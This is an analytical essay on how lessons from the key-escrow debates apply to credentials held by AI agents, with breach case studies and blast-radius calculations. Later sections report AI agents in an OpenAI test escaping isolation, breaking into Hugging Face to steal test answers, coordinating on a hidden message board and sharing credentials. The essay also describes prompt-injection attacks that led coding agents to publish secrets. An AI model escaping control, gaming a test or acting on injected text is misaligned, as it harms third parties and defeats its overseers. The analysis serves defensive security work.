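The last of these is the most relevant to the escrow debate. The two agencies did not say how much of this information the intruders had copied, or whether they had listened to any police wiretaps. Even a list of wiretap requests could help a foreign intelligence service work out which of its agents the FBI was watching.

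Salt Typhoon does not prove that a government back door let the Chinese in, though opponents of exceptional access often cite it as proof. In December 2024, a senior FBI official said that wiretap systems were only one of several targets, and that the intruders had entered them but had not necessarily used them to get into the networks (Nextgov/FCW, *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say*). At two of the companies, forensic evidence showed that the intruders had explored other parts of the network before moving to the wiretap system.

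Most of what officials have said about how the intruders got in concerns ordinary security failures. Cisco, which made many of the affected routers, found that the intruders had mostly logged in with stolen credentials. Route Fifty's *Salt Typhoon hackers exploited stolen credentials and a 7-year-old software flaw* (2025) adds that a fix for the one software flaw Cisco identified had been available since 2018. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint cyber security advisory on worldwide network compromises* attributes a broader set of Chinese intrusions, which partly overlaps with Salt Typhoon, mainly to publicly known flaws and "other avoidable weaknesses".

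Anne Neuberger, then a deputy national security adviser at the White House, said the intruders took over a single administrator account at one company that had access to more than 100,000 routers, Cybersecurity Dive reports. She wanted companies to divide their networks so that an intruder in one part couldn't reach the rest, according to The Record. The intruders also erased logs, and CyberScoop reports that the remaining ones were too poor to show how far the break-in had gone. The administrator account was in practice a master key, although it had nothing to do with wiretapping. It resembles the credentials that companies now give AI agents more closely than any escrow key does.

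T-Mobile did much better and largely avoided a wide breach. SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026) describes how T-Mobile's security team spent months looking for suspicious activity and found a compromised system at a data center in Bellevue, Washington. The security chief and three colleagues went there and cut the system's cable. CALEA applies to T-Mobile too, so an obligation to support wiretaps does not make a wide breach inevitable.

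The government had some warning. A June 2022 report commissioned by CISA found "major structural vulnerabilities" in American telephone networks. CISA kept it from the public until November 2026, when it came out through a lawsuit by EPIC, a privacy group. Senator Ron Wyden argues that earlier publication would have given Congress time to impose security standards and prevent the intrusions. He may be right about the standards, but the intruders did not get in through one of the weaknesses in the report, an old protocol that telephone networks use to exchange instructions. Former officials said in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) that the intruders had used it only for some early reconnaissance.

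Neuberger said in 2024 that voluntary security practices were inadequate. In September 2026, two leading senators nonetheless introduced a bill that would set up a group to write voluntary practices (Starks, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity*).

The public record on Salt Typhoon is also much thinner than the record on the Greek case. A body within the Department of Homeland Security was investigating, but the Trump administration removed its members soon after taking office in January 2025. Much of what is known comes from officials' briefings, and counts of affected companies vary widely. The White House counted nine American companies in December 2024, Nextgov/FCW reported about 80 providers worldwide that month, and by 2026 SC Media reported hundreds of companies.

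### The breach of the FBI's own surveillance network

On 17 February 2026 the FBI began investigating abnormal log entries on one of its own systems. The Associated Press obtained the FBI's notice to Congress, and Newsday published the AP's report. According to the notice, the system was unclassified and held personal information about people under investigation, along with the results of surveillance orders. Those results included records of the numbers a target's phone had called or received calls from, which the FBI collects without recording the conversations.

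*FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026), a Bloomberg article reprinted in Insurance Journal, reports that senior Justice Department officials classed the breach as a "major incident" on 23 March. This legal category covers breaches likely to harm national security and those that expose a large amount of personal information. The intruders had got past the FBI's controls through a vendor to a commercial internet provider, and the FBI later confirmed that a third party had been the route in.

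The remaining details of the breach come from unnamed sources. One told Reid, Lyngaas and colleagues at CNN that the FBI used the affected system to manage wiretaps and foreign intelligence warrants. The Record's *FBI investigating ‘suspicious activities’ on agency network following February incident* identifies the system as the Digital Collection System Network, which connects to the FBI's wiretapping tools. Fox News reported that the breach was confined to FBI systems in the Virgin Islands, according to TechRepublic's *FBI Declares Surveillance System Breach a ‘Major Incident’*.

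*Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets' phone numbers* (Nextgov/FCW, 2026) cites two people who said a breach of an FBI system had exposed the phone numbers of people the FBI was monitoring. The *Wall Street Journal* reported a suspected link to China, which Nextgov/FCW could not confirm, and the Justice Department's notice named no culprit. These accounts describe access to surveillance records, but not anyone starting a wiretap or listening to one.

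Stevenson (2026), in *Cyberattacks disrupt US Government systems as FBI probes suspected breach*, reports two later incidents that are separate from this breach. The first was a September attack that took information connected to an FBI recruitment website. The FBI had not confirmed the second, a suspected intrusion into the national database of warrants and criminal records.

Abelson and colleagues had concentrated on the security of the recovery agent and of officers' signature keys. In the FBI case, the weak point was the police's store of results, and the intruders got in through a supplier few people would have considered part of the wiretap system. A recovery center would have sent its keys to thousands of agencies, most with far less money for security than the FBI.

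### How much the cases prove

Athens is by far the strongest of the three cases because the intruders used the government's own means of access. Without the interception function, they would have had to build their own way to copy calls inside somebody else's switch. By contrast, Salt Typhoon could still have taken the call records, and probably many of the private communications, if the American companies had never built wiretap systems. Those systems mainly added information about court orders to what Salt Typhoon could take, and a telephone company has to keep some record of the court orders it receives, however it carries them out.

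None of the cases involved escrowed keys. A thief with escrow keys could decrypt old recordings, whereas the Athens intruders could hear only calls made after the tap began. But the thief would first have to obtain the encrypted traffic, while in Athens the switch delivered each call to the intruders' phones.

People write about these systems because they failed, and nobody has counted the wiretap systems that have run for thirty years without a serious breach. We therefore can't tell from the few known scandals how often breaches happen. Schneier adds an Italian scandal from 2006 to the Greek one and blames both on switches that American companies had to build with wiretap access under American law and then sold abroad. But a Swedish company made the switches used in Greece, so the American law can explain only part of that case.

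Undiscovered cases distort the count in the other direction. The Athens taps were discovered because the intruders made a mistake in their own update, and a more careful group might have kept listening for years. The number of known cases is therefore a minimum, and nobody knows how many remain undiscovered.

Even so, the cases support two of the predictions. One is that outsiders will attack lawful access systems and sometimes get in, even when large companies or the FBI run them. The other, made by Abelson and colleagues, is that covert access hides misuse from the person who would otherwise be most likely to notice it. The Greek prime minister had good reason to object to the tap on his phone and the power to act, but like a lawful wiretap, it gave him no sign that it was there.

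Levy and Robinson suggested that a messaging company could silently add a police officer to a conversation. The Athens case may be an even better test of that suggestion, because the intruders did much the same thing with telephone calls. They had the switch add one more listener, without stealing keys or breaking encryption.

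## Which findings carry over from decryption keys to an agent's credentials?

Most of an agent's credentials resemble authentication and signature keys, which the escrow researchers thought nobody should escrow. In 1998 Abelson and colleagues distinguished these keys, which prove who someone is or commit that person to something, from confidentiality keys, which decrypt data. A thief with a confidentiality key can read the owner's messages, while a thief with an authentication or signature key can sign a contract or authorize a payment in the owner's name.

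### Keys that read and keys that sign

It can make sense to keep a spare key to an encrypted file, because if you lose the only key, you lose the file. You can cancel a lost signature key, however, and get a new one with the same rights. Your old signatures remain valid because people check them with the public key. Abelson and colleagues therefore found "simply no legitimate uses" for recovering signature keys.

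Keeping a copy of a signature key also does harm. A signature is good evidence only if nobody but the signer could have made it, so once a recovery center holds a copy of the key, the signer can deny any signature. A business also needs a separate key for each signer, even when several people may send the same message, so that its auditors can tell who sent it.

This point applies to agents almost unchanged. Many organizations in Baron's survey ran agents under a shared account or a person's identity. In *Agent Authenticator*, Ganesan (2026) lists the resulting confusion over who did what as one of four recurring failures in security incidents involving agents' and developers' credentials.

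Treating the two kinds of key differently is still standard practice. NIST's draft *Recommendation for Key Management* (2025) advises against backing up private signature keys in most cases and against ever archiving them. It allows organizations to archive decryption keys for as long as they have data to decrypt. Britain's *Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000* makes a similar distinction. It lets the authorities order someone to hand over the key to seized data, but not a key intended only for electronic signatures and never used for anything else.

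That last condition is necessary because one key can do both jobs, which Abelson and colleagues warned made the risks worse. Many agents' credentials work this way. For example, a mailbox token may let an agent send mail as its owner and read years of stored messages.

CyberInsider's *Signal president warns AI agents are making encryption irrelevant* reports that the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly found a publicly accessible control panel for Clawdbot, an open-source AI agent, that contained a credential for linking new devices to someone's Signal account. Anyone who found the panel could have linked a device and read the owner's private messages, much as GCHQ's hidden participant would have done, even though the credential decrypts nothing by itself.

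Losing an agent's credential does much less harm than having it stolen. If the owner of a mailbox deletes the agent's token, the mail is still there and a new token will open it. Because no stored data depends on keeping a particular token, agents' credentials are much easier to manage than escrow keys. But a thief who uses a token before the owner cancels it can copy the whole mailbox.

Abelson and colleagues wrote that the dangers of key recovery might arise "perhaps even more intensely" with authentication, but they said little about why. For agents, a likely reason is that a thief with stolen credentials can alter and destroy data as well as read it. Ganesan cites the Shai-Hulud worm, which stole the tokens that programmers use to publish software packages. It then used them to publish copies of itself in the victims' packages, which a stolen decryption key would not have allowed.

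### How the two kinds of access compare

The table's second column describes the escrow system that governments wanted in the 1990s. Neither the 1998 report nor *Keys Under Doormats* discusses AI agents, so the judgments in the last column are inferences from their arguments.

| Question | Escrow key | Agent's credential | Does the finding carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the access? | The government | The company or person using the agent | Mostly no |
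| Is it covert? | Yes, by design | No, though owners often lose track of it | Mostly no |
| How widely is it imposed? | On all encryption products | Each owner decides | Mostly no |
| How fast must it be? | Within two hours, day or night | Immediate, while the agent works | Yes, strongly |
| How often is the secret in use? | At every recovery | Throughout every task | Yes, and the exposure is worse |
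| Can the owner revoke it? | A new key protects only new messages | Yes, but past actions and leaks remain | Partly |
| Can someone talk the holder into misuse? | Yes, with a forged request | Yes, with text that the agent reads | Yes, and it takes less effort |

A company that gives an agent a credential usually does so voluntarily and can inspect how the agent uses it. Many companies keep poor track of their agents, but they can fix this without anyone's permission. People whose keys were in escrow could not have refused access or found out when someone used it. The main 1998 argument against government access to keys therefore does not apply to most agents.

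**Speed.** The two-hour deadline would have prevented a recovery center from keeping its key offline or investigating an odd request. An agent needs its credential within moments, and Ganesan notes that no person checks each step it takes. A company that had to fetch a key from a safe for every step would lose most of the benefit of using an agent.

Speed also encourages owners to grant too much access in advance. Wei and Xiong (2026) point out in *Access Control for Agentic AI* that least privilege assumes somebody knows which permissions a program will need. An agent's needs depend on a plan it has not made yet. An owner who doesn't want the agent to stall halfway through a task will be tempted to give it more access than it is likely to use.

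Unlike a recovery center, which had to keep its key within easy reach for years, an agent needs its credential within reach only until the task is finished, and the owner can issue another one later. No regulation sets the agent's deadline either, so the owner can require a delay before the most dangerous actions. Companies are still under pressure to weaken protection for the sake of speed, but they aren't forced to, as they would have been under the government's requirements.

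**Frequency of use.** A recovery agent would have exposed its private key at every recovery. An AI agent uses its credentials constantly and often keeps them in files that other programs on the same machine can read. Ganesan describes a 2025 attack in which malicious versions of Nx, a tool for building software, collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines. The malicious code used AI tools it found on the machines to search for secrets.

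Frequent use also creates a risk that there was no reason to consider in the 1998 paper. The agent reads new text with each task, and any of it may contain an attacker's instructions. Storing the credential in secure hardware would make it very hard to copy, but the agent could still misuse it.

An AI agent may be easier to persuade than a key recovery center. A criminal needed a forged court order or a stolen signature key to deceive a recovery center, but may only have to send an email to attack a mail agent. Surapani and colleagues note that the inbox an agent has permission to read is also a source of hostile instructions.

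Wei and Xiong prove that this danger has a limit if software outside the model checks every action against a fixed list of permitted effects and correctly identifies what each action will do. Hostile text can then influence which permitted actions the agent takes, but it cannot add to the list. For example, if the owner has allowed the agent to send a summary only to Alice, an instruction to copy Bob will fail. Ordinary permissions are seldom so exact, and Wei and Xiong observe that permission to send mail doesn't specify which mail.

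**Revocation.** Cancelling a credential stops any further use of it, whereas a new escrow key could not protect messages already encrypted under the old one. But cancelling does not restore a deleted database or retrieve a leaked document, and the owner first has to know that something is wrong. Ganesan cites a survey that found 24,008 secrets in publicly posted configuration files for agents' tools, of which 2,117 were still valid.

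### A read-only mail assistant

A credential that lets an assistant read its owner's mailbox, but not send or delete anything, is close to an escrow key because the main danger is exposure. In 2015 Abelson and colleagues said their analysis also covered systems that give direct access to readable data. They cited Chinese hackers who broke into Google's database of surveillance targets, presumably to learn whom the US government was watching.

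The argument about forward secrecy in the key escrow debates suggests giving an AI assistant access only to the data it needs. An assistant that can read ten years of mail puts all of it at risk, although it may need only the last month to do its job. This is an inference, since forward secrecy strictly concerns encryption keys, but the reasoning is the same.

The danger also depends on what else the assistant can do. Matthew Green, a co-author of *Keys Under Doormats*, compares a read-only assistant to a person locked in a windowless room with your private files and no telephone (*Apple's Siri AI or more shouting into the void about private agents*, on his blog Cryptography Engineering, 2026). The files are safe, but the person can't do much for you.

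Suppose the assistant has to find a restaurant for six people. It reads in the guests' messages that one of them has an allergy, then searches the web for a suitable place. The search sends some of that private information to an outside company. An attacker could exploit the same route by emailing the assistant an instruction to search for something confidential. Green borrows the developer Simon Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out. Read-only permission on the mailbox stops the assistant from sending email, but it can still send information out through web searches.

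Read access can also give someone the power to act. Many online services email password-reset links, so anyone who can read a mailbox may be able to take over its owner's other accounts. Some assistants can also act directly in ways their job doesn't require. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to agents' tools, lists email summarizers that can delete or send messages as a common example of excessive permission.

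### A deployment agent with cloud administrator rights

A deployment agent installs new versions of a company's software on its servers. If it has administrator rights over the company's cloud account, it can also delete those servers. The escrow studies are less useful here because they hardly considered destruction. A company planning for this agent must consider whether it could restore its systems from backups the agent can't reach. That question did not arise for escrow keys, because decrypting data leaves the original intact.

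The 1998 argument that a thief could use one officer's signature key to request many other keys carries over to an agent's credentials. An attacker who steers the deployment agent could have it create a new administrator account and then use that account directly. The company might cancel the agent's credential and believe the problem was over while the attacker still had the new account.

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) explains why a list of an agent's permissions can miss this kind of power. An agent may have no access to sensitive data but still be able to approve someone else's access. If the deployment agent can't open the customer database but can change who is allowed to, its administrator rights are in effect a key to it.

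Abelson and colleagues' 1998 judgment that a certification authority's key is less dangerous than a recovery agent's needs revising for cloud credentials. They reasoned that a thief could directly use the authority's key only to forge certificates. An administrator's right to issue credentials resembles that key, since both create proof of identity. But a new cloud credential can open stored data immediately, so a thief who can issue one may do as much damage as someone who steals a recovery key.

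### An agent that can read the secret store

Many companies keep their passwords, API keys and tokens in a central service called a secret store. An agent may have permission to read the store but not to change anything in it. Each credential it reads may still let it act in another system. The scale that Parkinson and colleagues suggest would give this read permission the lowest weight, which might make it look harmless.

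Of the three examples, this is the closest to a key recovery center. Both keep many valuable secrets in one place and hand them over quickly on request, and in both, one stolen credential can lead to many more. The recovery center had to check a court order for each request, whereas a secret store generally checks whether the agent has permission to read an item but not the reason for the request.

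Ganesan describes a 2026 incident called Comment and Control that shows how such secrets can leak. An attacker wrote instructions into the title of a proposed code change. Several coding agents followed them and published secrets available in the environments where they were running, so the attacker did not have to break into the machines.

Recovering from a theft is easier than it would be for an escrow center, but it may still take a lot of work. NIST advises replacing every key affected by a compromise, so the company might have to replace every password, token and key the agent could read. New passwords and tokens will keep the thief out. But if the thief took keys to encrypted backups and has also copied the backups, new keys will not protect those copies. The escrow findings apply in full to these backup keys.

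*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) recommends using separate identities for reading and writing, and having software outside the model check each request. Separate identities would help the mail assistant and the deployment agent more than this one, because the data this agent reads consists of credentials, which it can then use to act.

### Does the owner's consent settle the matter?

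The escrow researchers objected to a risk that governments wanted to impose on everybody. A company that gives an agent administrator rights is risking its own systems, and it may reasonably decide that the work is worth the risk. Abelson and colleagues made a similar distinction, since they accepted that businesses could keep copies of their own keys. Their reports therefore don't support the claim that companies should never give agents wide access.

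But the businesses they had in mind knew who could recover a key and could audit each recovery. A company that doesn't know which credentials its agents hold has not made the same kind of decision.

The owner also can't consent for other people. In Green's example, the messages the assistant can read reveal that a friend is having an affair. The friend had no say in the assistant's access and probably doesn't know about it, so from his point of view it is covert. A company's customers are in much the same position when an agent can read their records.

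Governments could also compel access again. In his post on Cryptography Engineering, Green argues that an agent able to read everything and send messages could report its owner to the authorities, and that making it do so would mostly require changing its instructions. Britain can already order companies to change their products, as it did with Apple's encrypted backups. Green does not cite a case of a government ordering such a change to an agent. If one did, the agent would become a form of exceptional access, and the 1998 objections to covert and compulsory access would apply to it directly.

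### Companies already trust human administrators

Human administrators have held root accounts and cloud administrator rights for decades, and companies accept the risk because somebody has to do the work. This precedent is a good reply to anyone who thinks the escrow studies rule out master access altogether, but a weaker defense of giving an agent the same rights.

A human administrator, like a supervisor who keeps a company's spare keys, can question an email asking for the customer database, but an agent may treat the email as part of its task. Giving these rights to human administrators was not especially safe either, as Salt Typhoon showed by taking over a single administrator account. A company that copies an administrator's rights to an agent keeps that weakness and adds the risk that an outsider will manipulate the agent through text it reads.

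## How does one credential turn a single failure into a systemic one?

Suppose a company runs fifty systems, each with a 1% chance per year of leaking the credential it holds. If each credential opens only the system that holds it, the company can expect 50 × 0.01 = 0.5 compromised systems a year, or one every two years.

Now suppose the company gives all fifty systems the same credential for convenience. Each system still has a 1% chance of leaking its credential in a year, but a leak from any one of them now opens all fifty. The chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99^50 = 1 − 0.605 = 0.395, so the company's expected loss is 50 × 0.395, or about 19.75 systems a year, almost forty times as many as before.

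The company loses nothing in about six years out of ten and everything in the other four, so no single year's loss is close to that average.

Security engineers use the term "blast radius" for the resources and effects that one mistake or compromise can reach before someone has to grant a new authorization. The blast radius is one system in the first arrangement and fifty in the second. It is broader than a credential's scope because it also includes what a thief can do with any other credentials found along the way.

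### Copies, groups and vaults

The shared credential is stored in fifty places, so it has fifty chances to leak, and a leak from any one of them exposes everything the credential opens.

| Arrangement | Chance of any loss in a year | Expected systems lost per year | Chance of losing all fifty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifty separate credentials | 39.5% | 0.5 | Practically zero |
| Ten groups of five systems, one credential per group | 39.5% | 2.45 | Practically zero |
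| Two groups of 25 systems, one credential per group | 39.5% | 11.1 | 4.9% |
| One credential copied to all fifty systems | 39.5% | 19.75 | 39.5% |
| One credential in a single vault that has a 1% chance of leaking | 1% | 0.5 | 1% |

The vault has the same expected loss as fifty separate credentials, so the copies account for the whole increase in the average. But the average doesn't show that with the vault, every loss involves all fifty systems at once. A company that could rebuild one system over a weekend might not survive that.

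In the middle rows, where g systems share each credential, the expected loss is 50 × (1 − 0.99^g), which grows roughly in proportion to g when g is small. Splitting the fifty systems into ten groups of five removes about 88% of the loss from full sharing, so a company can get most of the benefit of compartmentalization without giving every system its own credential.

### Attackers prefer richer targets

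Leaks in the model are random, but thieves choose their targets. If access to fifty systems attracts enough extra effort to raise each system's chance of leaking from 1% to 3%, the expected loss with a shared credential rises to about 39 systems. With separate credentials, the expected loss would be 1.5 systems even at 3%, and thieves would have less reason to make the extra effort.

The 3% is only an illustration, since nobody has measured how much more effort attackers make when a credential is more valuable. Abelson and colleagues made the same argument in 1998 about a database of everyone's keys, also without figures.

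Few companies would knowingly give fifty systems the same password, so a credential usually comes to open many systems in less obvious ways. Three recent break-ins each show a different way.

### A secret shared between clusters at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions. Hugging Face published a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July.

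Hugging Face runs its software on several clusters, which are groups of machines managed by a program called Kubernetes. Dividing machines into clusters can limit the damage from a break-in, because an administrator of one cluster need not have rights in another. But one internal service, a connector, used the same credential on more than one cluster. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a setup error had also put the connector's account in the group with full administrator rights.

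trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* (2026) reports from the timeline that the credential made the agent an administrator of two clusters within one second. Until then, progress had been much slower. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, puts the whole climb, from running code in one small part of Hugging Face's systems to administering multiple clusters, at under 13 hours.

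Two mistakes produced this result. If the connector had used a different credential on each cluster, stealing one would have exposed only one cluster. If the shared credential had carried only the rights the connector needed, the agent would still have reached several clusters but could have done much less in each.

The damage was small compared with the blast radius. The only customer content the intruders accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with the test. They were looking for answers and had little reason to touch anything else once they found them. A saboteur with the same rights could have done far more.

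Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, and Fortune (2026) reports that most of them failed. A human intruder would have had to decide which of those attempts were worth the trouble. An agent can make each attempt with very little effort, so a company can no longer count on an overpowered credential staying unnoticed among thousands of ordinary ones. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) quotes a similar lesson from Hugging Face, that attacks at machine speed make "ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders".

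AI agents were the intruders in this case. The credential that let them spread belonged to an ordinary internal service, and it would have been just as dangerous if a human intruder had used it.

### The Microsoft key that could sign for anyone

Some credentials open many systems because they can create other credentials. When someone logs in to a Microsoft mailbox, an identity service checks who they are and issues a token, a short piece of data that the service signs with a private key. The mail system, which never receives the password, checks the signature and, if it is valid, opens the mailbox named in the token.

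A thief who steals a signing key can forge a token for any mailbox whose owner relies on that key, whereas a single stolen token opens only one mailbox until it expires. The thief can also forge a new token whenever one stops working, so cancelling the forged tokens one by one is useless. The company has to cancel the key, and with it every legitimate token the key has signed.

A single stolen credential led to a systemic failure at Microsoft in 2023. The main public account, the US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), found that a group called Storm-0558, which it linked to the Chinese state, had used a stolen signing key to read the mail of 22 organizations and 503 related personal accounts. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department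 alone.

Those numbers cover only what the intruders chose to read. The key would have let them into "essentially any Exchange Online account anywhere in the world".

The key should have put far fewer accounts at risk. Microsoft created it in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021, but it still worked in 2023. It was also meant only for consumer accounts, such as personal Outlook mailboxes, and Microsoft used different keys for companies and governments. At customers' request, Microsoft provided a single place to look up both sets of keys. But it did not properly update the software that services used to check tokens, so the mail system accepted a token signed with a consumer key for a government mailbox.

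The boundary between consumers and governments thus depended on other software performing a check correctly. The systems that accept a credential determine what it can reach, regardless of what its owner intended. So a company that lists the intended use of each of its agents' credentials may still be wrong about their blast radius.

Storm-0558 is also good evidence that attackers will work for years to get a key like this. The Cyber Safety Review Board reports that researchers connect the group with a 2009 campaign against Google and other companies, and with the 2011 theft of secrets used by login devices that tens of millions of people relied on. Microsoft pursued 46 hypotheses about how the group got the 2016 key, but still did not know when the Board finished its review.

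Many of the Board's recommendations would limit the damage from the next stolen key. Replacing keys automatically and often limits how long a stolen one is useful. Giving each customer a separate key limits how many mailboxes a stolen one opens, and Oracle's cloud already required this. Google was already recording most tokens in a database when it issued them, so it could refuse a token that had a valid signature but no matching record.

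The Storm-0558 intrusion matters for AI agents, although none was involved, because a company that lets an agent issue tokens gives it the same kind of power, usually over far fewer accounts. According to noze, the Hugging Face intruders also took a key for signing identity tokens and could then create valid tokens themselves.

### The supplier that held tokens for hundreds of companies

Separate credentials help much less when someone stores them all together. According to trackr.live, a single stored object at Hugging Face held 136 keys, so anyone who could read that object had all of them, however little access each key gave.

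The same thing can happen across companies that share a supplier. Drift, an AI chat agent from the sales software company Salesloft, talks to visitors on business websites. To pass on information from these chats, it needs access to its customers' accounts with other services, especially Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. Each company granted this access with an OAuth token, which Drift stored.

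In August 2025 intruders used stolen Drift tokens to copy data from one customer's Salesforce account after another. Google's Threat Intelligence Group dated the main campaign to 8–18 August, and Google put the number of potentially affected organizations at more than 700. Each token gave access to only one company's account, so the credentials were nominally as separate as the fifty in the first row of the table, but they failed together because one supplier held them.

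The thieves then searched the copied records for passwords, cloud keys and other credentials. Customer records often contain these because people paste them into support requests. The internet company Cloudflare found 104 of its API tokens in the data taken from its account and replaced them all, though it saw no sign that anyone had misused them. The Drift theft therefore exposed systems that had never been connected to Drift, and the count of affected Drift customers understates its extent.

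The AI agent in this case held the tokens. Nobody is known to have tricked the chatbot into anything, and a conventional program with the same tokens would have exposed its customers just as badly. But products like Drift make the problem more common, because an AI agent becomes more useful with each service its customers connect.

### Fifty agents running the same model

The three cases are good evidence of how far one credential can reach. But none of them began with someone manipulating an agent that legitimately held wide access, so they are no basis for estimating how often a company's own agents will go wrong, or how many will go wrong at once.

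The fifty-system model assumes that failures are independent. That assumption may not hold if the systems are agents running on the same language model, even if each has its own credential. A hidden instruction that works on one agent may well work on any other that reads it. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event defeats several safeguards that were supposed to fail independently.

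Let c be the yearly chance of an event that compromises all fifty agents together. In a year without such an event, each agent still has its own 1% chance of leaking its credential, so the expected yearly loss is 50 × (c + (1 − c) × 0.01).

If c is 1%, the expected loss is about one system a year, twice the original figure. The chance of losing all fifty rises from practically zero to 1%. If c is 10%, the company loses about 5.5 systems a year on average with separate credentials and 22.8 with a shared one. So separate credentials are still well worth having, but they cannot bring the expected loss below 50 × c. To go lower, the company has to make the common event rarer or stop it from reaching every agent. Running some agents on a different model might help, although two models can share a weakness.

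Nobody has a good estimate of c, but the Hugging Face attack is a reason not to assume that it is tiny. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from the independent AI evaluator METR, describes a break-in that agents coordinated over several days on an unauthorized message board. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but roughly 700 of them worked together, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026).

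The agents also attacked OpenAI's own systems. Willison, citing OpenAI's presentation, reports that they used the message board to share credentials during that attack. This is a more direct problem for the model than a common weakness. Once agents post credentials where the others can read them, giving fifty agents separate credentials no longer limits each agent to its own.

These conditions were unusual because OpenAI had disabled certain safeguards to measure what the models could do, according to its technical report, and the agents were all working on the same kind of test. Fifty agents that handle invoices and calendars would have less reason to pool their access. But a company that gives each agent its own credential should also check whether any agent can write to a place that the others read.

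### When central control is safer

A security manager might object that this doesn't justify spreading credentials across many teams. Fifty busy teams would each store their own badly, and nobody would notice when one leaked. A single team of specialists could guard one central point around the clock and repair it quickly.

This objection is hard to dismiss under the model's assumptions. If a central vault has a yearly chance q of leaking, the expected loss is 50 × q. The vault has a lower expected loss than fifty separate credentials whenever it is less likely to leak than a typical one of the fifty systems, which a competent team should be able to achieve. If the typical system has a 5% chance of leaking, as a neglected one might, a vault with a 1% chance cuts the expected loss to a fifth.

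If losing all fifty systems on the same day would do ten times as much damage as losing them on separate occasions, the vault has to be ten times safer to break even. It has to stay that safe after attackers learn what is inside. The credential must also stay in the vault, because if each system keeps a copy, the company is back to a 39.5% chance of losing everything.

The break-ins provide evidence for both sides. Central control worked very well for cancelling access. When Microsoft invalidated the stolen signing key, the intruders almost immediately switched to phishing, which suggests that they had lost access everywhere at once. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August 2025. At Hugging Face, speed mattered because the agents had left stolen keys on the public internet. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*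 describes how researchers came across the keys in September, when they were already useless because Hugging Face had revoked all its access keys in July.

Central standards also help. Microsoft's services had used different software libraries for token checks, and the Cyber Safety Review Board found that this made it harder to check tokens correctly and to make the later repairs. It recommended that all of a provider's services use the same libraries. A flaw in a shared library would affect every service, but the company could fix it in one place.

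Central monitoring worked less well than monitoring by one independent customer with good records. Microsoft controlled the whole system but did not detect the theft of its own key. The State Department, a customer, noticed strange access to its mail because its staff had written a custom alert, using a log that Microsoft provided only with a more expensive license. Most customers had no such log.

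A central point of failure can also be harder to fix, because so much depends on it. Microsoft used to replace its consumer signing keys by hand. In 2021 that process contributed to a major cloud outage, so Microsoft stopped replacing the keys, and one from 2016 still worked in 2023. A company that replaces one of fifty separate credentials can break at most one system, but it may put off replacing a credential that everything relies on until someone steals it.

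OpenAI's test environment relied on a single guarded point. The agents could get outside software only through one internal service, which was meant to keep them off the internet. They found a previously unknown flaw in this service and also used the service as a message board. After their activity caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI repaired the flaw and deleted the messages. By 8 July, Willison reports, the agents had found another way to communicate through the same service. OpenAI concluded that its controls for preventing, detecting and limiting attacks must be independent of one another. It also plans to centralize its response to incidents.

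Those two plans are compatible, because a company can manage credentials centrally without creating one that opens everything. A central team can set the rules, keep the list of which agent holds what, collect the logs and cancel access. An intruder who took over only the power to cancel could lock every agent out, which would be disruptive, but could not use it to read any mailbox. The danger returns when the central service can also issue credentials or use them on an agent's behalf, as a credential broker does, because an intruder who took over the service could then reach everything it manages.

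## In what sense is an AI agent an insider?

In computer security, an insider is someone who misuses legitimate access. Abelson and colleagues warned that ideology, greed or blackmail could corrupt the people who design, build or staff a key recovery system. Careful staffing could reduce the risk but not remove it.

An AI agent with valid credentials has the same kind of access as a human insider, and it can do harm without breaking into anything. It's less clear whether an agent can be disloyal, but the records of human insiders suggest that disloyalty was only part of the problem.

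### Insiders at Telecom Italia

In 2015 Abelson and colleagues wrote that between 1996 and 2006 insiders at Telecom Italia, a large telephone company, had apparently enabled the wiretapping of 6,000 people, including politicians, judges and journalists. The motive appeared to be money, possibly through blackmail.

"Wiretapping" may not be the right word for the Telecom Italia case. The European digital rights group EDRi reported in *Telecom Italia wiretapping scandal* (2006) that investigators had apparently found wiretaps. But two months later the company's new chairman, Guido Rossi, told Italian senators that a Milan judge's 344-page order attributed no interception to the company or its employees (Senato della Repubblica, *Indagine conoscitiva sul fenomeno delle intercettazioni telefoniche*, 2006).

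Rossi had an obvious interest in saying so, but two later rulings also concern something narrower than wiretapping. A Milan court convicted seven people of compiling illegal dossiers on politicians, bankers, journalists and footballers, according to the Italian news site Blitz Quotidiano. The company's former head of security, Giuliano Tavaroli, had already accepted a sentence of four years and two months.

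Christian Vieri, one of the footballers, sued. The Tribunale di Milano (2012) found that people had unlawfully checked the calls to and from his phones. An employee of Telecom Italia's mobile company testified that a manager had asked her to look into Vieri. She used the computer in the manager's office and wrote down the numbers that came up most often. A private investigator testified that an earlier round of checks had not involved listening to calls.

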